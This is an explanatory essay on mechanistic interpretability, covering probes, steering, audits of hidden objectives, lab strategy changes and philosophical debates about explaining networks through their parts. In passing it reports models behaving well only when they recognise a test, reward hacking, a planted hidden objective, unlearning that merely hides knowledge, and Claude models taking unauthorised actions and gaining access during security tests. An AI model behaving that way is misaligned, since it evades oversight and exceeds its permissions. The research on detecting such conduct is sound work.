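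The number of bits needed for interpretation is harder to determine because it depends on what the reader already knows. Gauderis and colleagues suggest assigning fewer bits to the components we expect to be easier to understand. Shorter descriptions would then be easier to understand, but only if those expectations are right. The framework is useful because it makes such choices explicit, though no one has yet tried it on a large model.

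Being slightly shorter may also be a poor reason to prefer one explanation over another. In their experiments, Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject a completely different explanation.

### Keeping what recurs

Hu and colleagues recommend looking for what stays the same across training runs and models. For sparse autoencoders, that could mean studying shared regions of activation space, or keeping only the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues tried the second option, building a new autoencoder from the features that recurred most often across several others. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder.

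This approach requires many training runs, which would be expensive for a leading model. It may also discard real features that are rare or hard to find. A feature can also recur because every run makes the same mistake. For example, every run includes the sparsity penalty that leaves pigs out of a "mammal" feature. Agreement between runs is good evidence that a feature isn't an accident of the starting weights, but it is much weaker evidence that the model uses the feature.

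A recurring description may also be too general to be useful. For example, one description fits both the Clock and the Pizza algorithms but can't be used to predict where the Pizza algorithm performs poorly.

### Accepting several descriptions

Paulo and Belrose conclude, more modestly, that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up activations but not a complete list of what the model uses. Méloux and colleagues also consider this pragmatic view, in which an explanation must help people predict or control the network but needn't be the only one that does. They compare it to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

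For many purposes this is probably the best position. Someone who wants to correct one behaviour needs an explanation that predicts the effects of the correction, and it doesn't matter much if another explanation predicts them equally well. But two explanations that have made the same predictions in every test so far may predict different results for the next intervention, so the explanation still has to be tested on the kind of change that person plans to make.

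The pragmatic view is much less satisfactory for showing that something is absent from a model. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a complete list of features could help show that a model will never lie. If a third of the features in one autoencoder are missing from eight others, the absence of a deception feature from one autoencoder is weak evidence that the model has no such feature.

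## Does knowing the parts help anyone predict or correct the whole?

Even an explanation that only has to be useful must be tested against an alternative. Suppose an autoencoder feature detects harmful requests with 90% accuracy. That is of little use if an ordinary probe, which takes a minute to train, reaches 99%. Researchers therefore choose a task that matters to people with no interest in interpretability, solve it once with the parts they have found and once with the simplest method available, and compare the results. If the parts do worse, they aren't necessarily wrong, because the task may need a different feature. But if a decomposition had found the units a model works with, we would expect it to do better than the simple method fairly often.

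### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a comparison of this kind. The task was to tell from a model's activations whether a user wants help with something harmful. They chose it partly because it seemed to favour autoencoders. An ordinary probe gives a weight to every number in the activation x, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe limited to k readable features should have less room to do so:

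ordinary probe: score = v·x + c
sparse probe: score = w₁f₁ + … + w_k f_k + c

The team trained probes on 4,046 prompts to Google's Gemma 2 9B and tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick a model into complying. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but asked only how many words it contained. The test prompts used jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training prompts.

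The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single feature could fit even the training examples, but about 20 together could. Those 20 also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected them to do better. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of x, and this probe also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts. Since it could use every number in the reconstruction, the limit on the number of features can't fully explain the drop. The autoencoder seems to have lost some of the information about harmful intent.

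The features did help in one way, by exposing differences in formatting between the harmful and harmless examples, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. The team removed these differences before the comparison. Removing them probably helped the ordinary probe, which might otherwise have relied on them. But Smith and colleagues thought they could have found the differences by simpler means. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a similar pattern, in which early gains from autoencoders disappeared each time the researchers looked hard for a better alternative.

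Single neurons have done somewhat better as detectors of harmful text. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons in open models by reading what activates them and what they add to the output, without using labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So knowing what a part does can substitute for labelled data when none is available.

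Even companies committed to decomposition use probes for this sort of work. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. "Know" is a strong word for what a probe can establish, but a probe used as an alarm only needs to give a signal that reliably accompanies the cheating.

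### Steering with features, neurons and prompts

To steer a model, researchers add a direction v to its activations while it writes:

x′ = x + αv, where α sets the strength.

The direction can come from an autoencoder feature, from a neuron's output weights or from the difference between activations on two kinds of text. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compared such methods with prompting on Gemma 2 models. The model had to bring in a given concept while still answering the user's request fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, averaging about 0.9 out of 2, while autoencoder features averaged about 0.2. Smith and colleagues cite this result among their reasons for turning to other research.

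Some of the shortfall may come from how people choose features. A feature can respond to a concept without doing much to make the model mention it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. The result for neurons also fits this explanation. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons partly by their output, and those neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Steering with them needed no training because a neuron's output direction is already in the weights.

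A prompt is no help when the aim is to stop a model from noticing something. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe such a case. When Anthropic ran its existing safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it during the tests:

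v = x(first prompt) − x(second prompt)
x′ = x − αv

The rate rose to about 8%. This is among the clearest practical successes of working with a model's internals, but it didn't depend on decomposition. Despite years of effort on autoencoders, their features did no better than a direction from a single pair of prompts. The 8% is also hard to interpret, because subtracting a direction can have side effects. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes telling these side effects apart from a real loss of test awareness as a core difficulty.

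Successful steering is also weak evidence of a direction's normal role. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, each at a different strength. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but steer towards an unrelated third task when added together. Neither result should be possible if a direction has a fixed meaning and its length only sets the intensity. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so they may be unusual. But someone who had tested the first vector at only one strength would have given it a convincing but incomplete label.

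### Finding a fact and changing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether the place where a model stores a fact is also the best place to change it, which would make models simpler to correct. They located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. This method adds noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations in one place at a time to see where the answer comes back. They also edited the weights of different MLP layers to replace the fact with a false one.

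The location found by tracing was not a useful guide to which layer to edit. The layer an edit targeted predicted its success far better than the strength of the tracing effect at that layer did.

Tracing can correctly identify where a model gets its answer and still be a poor guide to where to edit it. Suppose layer 5 adds 4 to the logit for "Paris" when the prompt is a question about where the Eiffel Tower is, and layer 8 adds nothing. Tracing would identify layer 5 as the source of the answer. But an edit could make layer 8 subtract 4 from "Paris" and add 4 to "Rome". The model would then answer "Rome" because the edit would override layer 5's contribution without removing it.

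The difference matters most when the aim is to make a model forget something dangerous. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead. They compare the mechanism to a backdoor, in which a particular kind of input triggers special behaviour. Examining the neurons helped to explain this failure, which would look like success from the models' lower benchmark scores alone.

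### Searching a model for a hidden goal

An audit is harder than detection or steering because researchers don't know in advance what they are looking for. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, set up an audit as a game. They trained a model to satisfy any preference it had learned to attribute to reward models, the automated graders used in training. It had learned from invented documents that these graders favor odd features, such as chocolate in recipes. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

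Three teams found the hidden objective, using methods that included autoencoder features, conversations designed to make the model reveal its objective, and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could talk to the model but had neither its weights nor its training data, did not. The result shows that an audit can work, but not how much looking inside the model helped compared with reading its training data. An outside auditor, unlike the model's developer, often can't do both.

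*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of features with ordinary text. One copy of the language model describes an activation in writing, and another copy reconstructs the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction close to the original. On a benchmark of deliberately misaligned models, AI agents with this tool did better than agents using the alternatives, and could succeed without access to the training data.

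Anthropic also used it before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. This is useful evidence, but the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so a description could help with reconstruction and still include an invented detail. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace a description to the part of the activation behind it, and that the tool may hallucinate the thoughts people want to monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rightly checked their main findings with independent methods, but the need for such checks makes the tool better suited to finding leads than to drawing conclusions.

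Natural language autoencoders don't divide the model into parts. A practical reason for preferring them, given in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is that the output of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs is still complex and needs interpretation. Neurons have also helped with audits. Using models with deliberately planted faults, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original and found neurons responsible for the new behaviour. This is one of the better cases for decomposition because the auditor doesn't have to guess the fault before looking for it, but the method requires the original model.

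### What a model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, also turns activations into words, but by a fixed calculation. It builds on an older tool called the logit lens, which takes an activation from the middle of a model and converts it to scores for words as if it came from the last layer. That works poorly in early layers, where the model may represent things differently. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* corrects for the difference by measuring what a small change in an activation does to the model's final activations, at the same position and all later ones. This is a matrix of rates of change, known as a Jacobian. The lens averages it over many positions in 1,000 texts:

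J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h
readout = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here h is the activation to be read, norm rescales the result, W is the model's own matrix that turns final activations into logits, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words.

The averaging is meant to separate what an activation represents from how the model happens to be using it. Suppose a small step in some direction changes two logits as follows:

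| Text | Effect on "Texas" | Effect on "Austin" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A question about a state capital | 2 | 3 |
| A list of states | 3 | 0 |
| A story set on a ranch | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 1 |

The direction does more to promote "Austin" in the first text, but across all three texts it mainly promotes "Texas", so the lens lists "Texas" first.

The lens often shows words for things that appear in neither the input nor the output. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done". In other examples, it showed that the model had detected a bug in some code, or had identified suspicious search results as an attempt to manipulate it. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the words included "reward" and "bias". The earlier experiment, in which Claude registered a blackmail scenario as "fake" without saying so, also used this lens.

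The account behind the lens led to a new way of correcting a model. If a model reasons silently with representations of what it might say, then changing what it would say should change how it reasons. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although the training had not covered that directly. Removing the new representations largely undid the improvement. This is better evidence than a successful detector because the explanation predicted an effect there was otherwise little reason to expect, and the removal linked that effect to the mechanism.

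In its basic form, the lens can only name concepts that correspond to a single token. Its readouts from roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise, and most of the model's features lie outside the space it describes. If no alarming words appear in the readouts, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model has no alarming plans. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace some of the noise to text positions where rates of change are erratic. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readouts.

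Results from outside Anthropic are mixed. The commentaries on the paper by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues include a replication of some findings on an open model, but *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failure to replicate on a much older and smaller model. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the lens detects something significant, whether or not the comparison with a "global workspace" in the brain is valid.

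### Google DeepMind changes its aims

By late 2025, results on practical tasks had led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to move away from complete reverse engineering, a change it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now starts from a safety problem and picks a "proxy task" that can be measured on today's models and should track progress on that problem. It tries the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only when those fail.

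One reason the group gives is that models had begun to show behaviour worth investigating, such as scheming and recognising when they were being tested. Another is that complete reverse engineering still looked far out of reach, partly because autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing and because self-repair makes the results of interventions harder to interpret. The group also criticises itself for spending much of 2024 improving autoencoders' reconstruction without knowing how small the error had to be for any particular purpose. It says it learned far more from the tests on practical tasks.

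*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still recommends autoencoders for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but recommends building a dataset when the target is clear. This fits the evidence from audits and probes well. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports the gloomier view that the most ambitious version of the original project is "probably dead".

Proxy tasks can mislead too. The group gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test made of such cases but fail against a model that deceives more carefully. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more broadly that once researchers have to beat outside methods on a task, the work that survives is whatever performs best, whether or not anyone understands the model better. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* replies that understanding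 can itself be the task, such as finding a hidden goal or predicting the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a behaviour.

### Anthropic follows

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), the team's main aim used to be to understand models fully by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In the year before the update, it focused more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies models' cognition at other levels of abstraction, without necessarily starting from the smallest parts.

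Models' written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to how they reach their answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If less of a model's reasoning is visible in its text, people monitoring it have to examine its activations.

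Another reason is that there are now real incidents to explain. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration gave them internet access. In a fourth, during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Investigators want to know how the model interpreted the situation when it acted. Lindsey considers this a natural question for interpretability, and answering it doesn't require a complete list of parts.

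### Why others still want the whole

Many researchers still pursue the older aim. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on it full time, and its list of names includes Bushnaq, Braun, Sharkey and Olah.

Some of them can reasonably say that the practical failures count against only one kind of part, since most of the disappointing comparisons tested sparse autoencoders. Cammarata argues that researchers can instead study a network's own neurons and circuits, with AI agents running the experiments at scale. He writes that the outlook may be "far better than I'd feared". The dispute over neurons is still open, but if he is right, the results from Google DeepMind are weak evidence about what a better decomposition could do. So far, though, the main practical advantage of neurons is that they need no training.

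Others object to judging basic science by its early uses. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them, and being limited to plans that would produce results within ten years. A reply points out that most progress comes from smaller, cumulative steps. Google DeepMind's group calls complete reverse engineering one bet among several and can't rule out that it will succeed, but also wants to measure its value by results on tasks.

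A complete decomposition of a model could also show that a mechanism is absent, which no set of detectors can do. No existing method comes close to fully decomposing a leading model.

### The goal for 2027

Amodei set a target for interpretability in his 2025 essay. According to Longterm Wiki, Anthropic wants it to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. As of December 2026, Anthropic's researchers can find some problems in some models, including traces of planted goals and unspoken awareness of being tested. It is hard to say whether these amount to "most" problems without a list of the problems a model has. Auditing games supply such a list, but only for faults that somebody planted, and a tool that finds those may not find faults that arise by accident. Nobody has a list for a newly released model. Lindsey's update makes it a more immediate priority to detect problems and to evaluate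 the tools that monitor activations.

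## Is explanation by parts the right aim for complex learned systems?

Google DeepMind and Anthropic moved away from complete reverse engineering largely for practical reasons, and a better way of dividing networks might bring them back. Some critics think no division would be good enough, because a large trained network is the wrong kind of system to explain through its parts. Versions of this argument are much older than neural networks. These arguments are easier to judge once we separate two claims that are both called reductionism.

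A network consists of weights and the operations that use them, and nothing else makes it answer "Austin". Few people dispute this, but many dispute a second claim, that the best way to understand a network is to find its parts and describe how they interact.

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) calls a system complex if it has many parts that interact in ways that aren't simple. He argues that someone can be a reductionist in principle and a holist in practice, because the behaviour of the whole follows from the parts and the laws of their interaction but may be very hard to work out. The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Reductionism* (2008). Physics has no separate ingredient for the lift on an aircraft's wing, but engineers still calculate with wings and airflow because calculating with quarks would be hopeless. Yudkowsky holds that these levels belong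 to our descriptions of the aircraft, not to the aircraft itself.

### Two watchmakers

Simon also had a reason to expect complex systems to divide cleanly into parts, which he illustrated with two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Both make watches with 1,000 parts, and customers often interrupt them by phone. Whenever Tempus answers, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora first builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and finally joins ten of the larger units into a watch. He has to assemble 111 units for each watch (100 + 10 + 1), but when he is interrupted he loses only his work on the current unit.

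If p is the chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part, the average number of parts he has to add before he completes a unit of n parts is

((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p.

For a whole watch, this gives:

| Chance of interruption per part | Parts Tempus adds | Parts Hora adds | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,000 | 1,174 | about 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 | about 1.5 |

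Simon's rough estimate for the first row was 4,000. He assumed that Hora puts together about five parts in each attempt, but nine in ten attempts reach all ten parts. The mistake doesn't affect his conclusion that complex things evolve much faster if there are stable intermediate forms. Most complex systems in nature should therefore consist of subsystems within subsystems.

The parable gives much less reason to expect this of trained networks. Hora's advantage nearly disappears when interruptions are rare, and training has little that resembles an interruption. Each step slightly changes the weights left by the previous one, so a half-formed mechanism doesn't have to be rebuilt from scratch. Some mechanisms do build on others, as induction heads build on previous-token heads, but we know this from studying networks, not from Simon's argument.

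### Rooms and cubicles

Simon's other idea carries over better. A system is decomposable if its behaviour is just the sum of what its parts do independently, according to *Complex systems* (2011), a commentary on his work. In a nearly decomposable system, the parts do affect one another, but only weakly. Simon's example is a building with well-insulated rooms, which thin partitions divide into cubicles. Suppose that room A has cubicles A1 and A2, room B has B1 and B2, and heat flows between them at these rates per hour:

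| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

If the cubicles start at 30, 20, 14 and 10 degrees, then after three hours those in the same room are within about a tenth of a degree of each other. The rooms still differ by more than 12 degrees, and that gap takes about 70 hours to halve. So for the first few hours we can study each room alone. After that, one thermometer per room is enough, because a room affects its neighbour only through its average temperature.

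Transformers partly fit this picture. When a researcher removes an attention head, everything else in the residual stream becomes slightly stronger because of a change in a single overall quantity, the size of the stream. But a backup head that supplies the name the missing head would have supplied is responding to something much more specific than an average.

The residual stream makes explanation by parts harder, because any component can read what any earlier one wrote. Simon found a similar exception in economies. Most industries deal mainly with a few others, but consumption has strong links to nearly all of them, so he gave it a special place in his account. Treating the residual stream the same way might work if each component reads only a small part of it.

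*Complex systems* raises the objection that some important parts don't belong to any one subsystem. A business lobby, for example, may influence a government's policies and a healthcare company's strategy. Induction heads similarly continue repeated text in one circuit and help the model avoid a repeated name in another. A network could therefore have identifiable parts without being a neat hierarchy.

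Simon also suspected that complex systems without a hierarchy may largely escape our understanding, so the ones we understand would look hierarchical even if many others weren't. This bias is a concern for interpretability because researchers mostly publish the circuits they understand.

### What an explanation has to rule out

Philosophers of science developed ideas like Simon's into a general account of explanation. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), Bechtel and Richardson describe how scientists often assume that an unfamiliar system does its task through simpler operations, and that each operation takes place in an identifiable part. Either assumption can fail, and they discuss the neural networks of the time as a possible example. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), by Machamer, Darden and Craver, defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from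 a starting condition to a final one. A list of labelled neurons isn't yet an explanation by this definition, because it leaves out the organisation.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, want the field to examine its own assumptions and explanatory strategies as well as the models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to state explicitly what counts as a mechanistic explanation. In their view, it must refer to things that really exist in the model and follow an unbroken chain of causes from input to output. It must also match the model's intermediate steps as well as its answers, and it must be possible to prove it wrong. This standard is hard to meet, since an attribution graph with error nodes, for example, has gaps in its causal chain.

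Yudkowsky illustrates the last requirement in *Fake Explanations* (2007). A physics teacher shows students a metal plate next to a radiator. The near side is cool and the far side is hot. Some students suggest heat conduction as the cause, but the teacher had turned the plate around. "Heat conduction" would have sounded just as convincing if the near side had been hot, so it could not help the students predict which side would be hot.

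This is because the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1, so an explanation can give one outcome a higher probability only by giving others lower ones. If the network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, starts with x + y, the swap described earlier should give 12, while other possibilities give 15, 9 or 6. The claim that "the arithmetic is spread over many neurons" may well be true, but it fits all four results, so it doesn't help anyone predict which will occur. Suppose this vague claim gives each result a probability of 0.25, and the specific claim gives 12 a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. A result of 12 then favours the specific claim by about 4 to 1, and any other result counts against it by 25 to 1.

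John Wentworth's *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* (2019) explains why such predictions might need parts. In a gears-level model, the parts constrain one another, so someone who sees one gear turn can work out what the others do. A black-box model, which only relates inputs to outputs, takes less work to build but is less dependable when conditions change. For example, the two small networks agree on inputs of 0 and 1 but differ at one half, so their outputs at 0 and 1 are not enough to predict their outputs at one half.

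However, an explanation can rule out a great deal without mentioning parts. Boyle's law relates the pressure and volume of a gas at a fixed temperature, and it excludes almost every combination of the two without referring to molecules. The need to rule things out is therefore a good argument against vague explanations, but not against higher-level ones.

### When more is different

In *More Is Different* (1972), Anderson accepts that all ordinary matter obeys the same basic laws, but denies that anyone can reconstruct the world from them. His simplest example is ammonia, whose molecule is a small pyramid with nitrogen at one corner and three hydrogen atoms at the others. The nitrogen passes between the hydrogens about 30 billion times a second, turning the pyramid inside out. Hydrogen phosphide, a molecule twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms,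 never invert, and those from living things all twist the same way.

The basic laws involved are symmetric between left and right. Ammonia's stationary state has the same symmetry because it is an equal mixture of the pyramid and its inverse, but a sugar molecule keeps one form. Even for ammonia, Anderson challenges readers to predict the inversion from the laws of quantum mechanics without first picturing the pyramid. New behaviour in large systems can be extremely hard to predict. For example, physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before anyone explained it.

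Something similar is true of networks. The rule for updating weights fits on one line, but nobody deduced from it that a network trained on modular addition would use Fourier transforms. Anderson's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that listing a model's neurons will make its behaviour obvious.

In "More Is Different", Anderson expects it to be nearly impossible to build up from the parts to the whole, but he doesn't argue against taking things apart. He says that analysis, which goes from the whole to the parts, can be fruitful, as in the reduction of genetics to biochemistry. Interpretability research also starts from a working whole. However, Anderson's physics deals with enormous numbers of interchangeable particles, such as water molecules, whereas swapping two weights in a network usually changes what it computes. An average that describes water perfectly could therefore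 leave out what we want to know about a network.

### The same behaviour from different parts

In *Special Sciences* (1974), the philosopher Jerry Fodor concludes that economics can have laws that physics can't replace. His best-known example is Gresham's law, which says that bad money drives out good. Every payment is a physical event, but money can be coins, banknotes, strings of shells or signatures on cheques, and these have nothing interesting in common physically. A physical description of all payments would therefore be an endless list of unrelated cases, and there is no law of physics about that list. Philosophers use the term multiple realisation for cases like this, where different physical arrangements can realise the same higher-level kind.

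The Clock and the Pizza are two ways a neural network can do modular addition. If we want a statement that covers both kinds of network, we should look for it somewhere other than their neurons. The same is probably true of many statements about how language models behave, since different models may produce the same behaviour through different circuits.

But an explanation of one model doesn't have to cover all the others. Fodor himself thought it worth studying lower levels to find out how physical events come to follow the higher-level laws, and why those laws have exceptions. The Pizza's difficulty with 10 + 4 is such an exception, and someone who knew only that the network adds numbers on a circle wouldn't expect it.

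### Too complex to summarise?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) apply the argument from complexity to AI. They describe large models as complex systems, with huge numbers of components and countless weak, nonlinear connections between them. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists try to explain a decision neuron by neuron. Drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, because too many small influences contributed. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it ambitious to expect a clearer account of an AI's reasoning than people can give of their own.

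They also point out that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation would have to be roughly a billion times smaller than the model. If that much compression were possible, they argue, a much simpler model might have been enough. A short explanation will also leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

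They add that the field has a poor record, from saliency maps to sparse autoencoders. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers worked for months to find the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task. Those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

The comparison of sizes is the weakest of these arguments, because it assumes that an explanation of one behaviour must summarise the whole model. A paragraph can explain one entry in an encyclopaedia without summarising the rest, and a terabyte can hold a billion one-kilobyte explanations. An explanation is also no worse because a simpler system could do the same job. A simple program could replace the network that adds modulo 113, and the explanation of that network is still among the best we have.

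The more repetition something contains, the shorter its description can be. Herbert Simon illustrates this with a square of 64 letters in which the same blocks recur. By naming the blocks, he describes the whole square with 35 symbols. The size of a file doesn't show how much repetition it contains.

The objection about rare cases is much stronger. Goodfire's Colorado neuron has a rare mode for tornadoes that a short description could easily miss. But knowing the parts can also reveal unusual failures. OpenAI's researchers used their account of the bracket circuit to predict that it would fail on long nested lists, and the full model did fail on them.

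Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying models from the top down. In representation engineering, an approach that Hendrycks helped to develop, researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthen or suppress them. One argument for this is that models often keep most of their behaviour when whole layers are missing, so single components may reveal less than how the components are organised. A good practical argument is that no decomposition did better than a simple direction at suppressing Claude's awareness of being tested.

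But a pattern at this level can mislead in the same ways as a neuron or a circuit. A direction can change an answer through a path the model doesn't normally use, and one vector can steer a model towards different tasks depending on its strength. Top-down work therefore needs the same controls as work on parts.

A more radical objection is that some behaviour may be computationally irreducible, meaning that no method predicts it faster than running the system. This hardly matters for a single prompt, because running the model is easy. It matters more for an AI agent that will meet situations nobody can try out in advance, though broad predictions might still be possible, just as a room's temperature can be predicted without tracking every molecule.

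### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested standard neuroscience methods on a system that was already understood, the MOS 6502. This chip was used in the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, the Atari games console. They had a complete wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors and a simulation that recorded the state of every one. The "behaviours" they studied were three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

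They disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each game still produced its first picture:

| Effect of disabling a transistor | Number of transistors |
| --- | --- |
| No game fails | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

The chip's transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and a game may or may not need a given operation while it starts up. A careless reader might instead conclude that the chip has transistors dedicated to Donkey Kong.

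Recording the chip's activity was misleading too. Some transistors switched on at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, as a neuron in the visual system might. Jonas and Kording show five of these transistors, none of which had any direct connection with brightness. When they reduced the activity of the whole chip to six patterns, some matched real signals, including the chip's clock. But knowing that a chip has a clock explains very little about how it processes information.

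This is a strong argument against the methods but not against explanation by parts, because engineers understand the chip through its parts. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders form part of the arithmetic unit. The neuroscientific methods failed to find these known parts. An individual transistor was too small a part to explain a game, and "needed for Donkey Kong" was the wrong kind of role to give it.

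The study is also a warning for interpretability, because Jonas and Kording had the same kind of access to their simulated chip that researchers have to a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that observations of a network are exact and that anyone can repeat an intervention perfectly. Both were true of the chip, but that wasn't enough to explain how it worked. Interpretability researchers can make similar errors. A head that a model needs in order to choose "Mary" isn't necessarily a head for names, and a neuron's top examples can suggest the wrong role, as a transistor's activity did.

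Interpretability researchers, though, have more control over their experiments. Jonas and Kording say their lesions would have been far more informative if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running. Researchers can do the equivalent with a language model by choosing two prompts that differ in a single word.

Researchers can also replace a part's value with one from another run. Unlike disabling the part, this helps to show what it represents.

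Jonas and Kording note that anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. This is harder with a language model, because nobody has a list of its modules. Nobody designed the model either, so it may not have modules as tidy as a chip's.

### A broken radio

*Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002), a satirical essay by a cell biologist, inspired the chip study. Lazebnik imagines biologists trying to repair a transistor radio with about a hundred components. They sort the components by colour and shape, then remove them one at a time. One researcher finds that a long metal object is essential and names it the Most Important Component. Another finds a radio that works without it but needs a piece of graphite, the Really Important Component. Supporters of each component argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which one the radio needs.

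Interpretability researchers could easily have the same argument about two attention heads that can stand in for each other.

These methods would let the biologists replace a burnt-out component, but they probably wouldn't help with one that was only out of tune, because its appearance and connections would be normal. The two-neuron network described earlier shows how much tuning matters. Its output is h₁ − 2h₂, which is 1 when exactly one input is on. If we change the 2 to a 1, the output for the input (1,1) becomes 2 − 1 = 1 and the network becomes an "or" gate, but a diagram of its parts and connections would look the same as before.

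Lazebnik's remedy is a precise, quantitative language like the one engineers use. An engineer's diagram gives the value of each component and lets other engineers recognise familiar units, such as an amplifier. Interpretability researchers already have the value of every weight, but they have far fewer familiar units, though "induction head" is a start. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider this a reversal of the usual situation in science, where physicists, for example, look for equations to describe what they observe. Interpretability researchers start with the equations and must experiment to find out what they mean.

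Lazebnik rejected the excuse that cells are too complex for such methods. The inside of a radio would overwhelm most biologists but not an engineer, so how complex something seems depends partly on how well we understand it. This is a fair reply to anyone who gives up early, but some systems may stay complex even after we find the right language to describe them.

### Several levels at once

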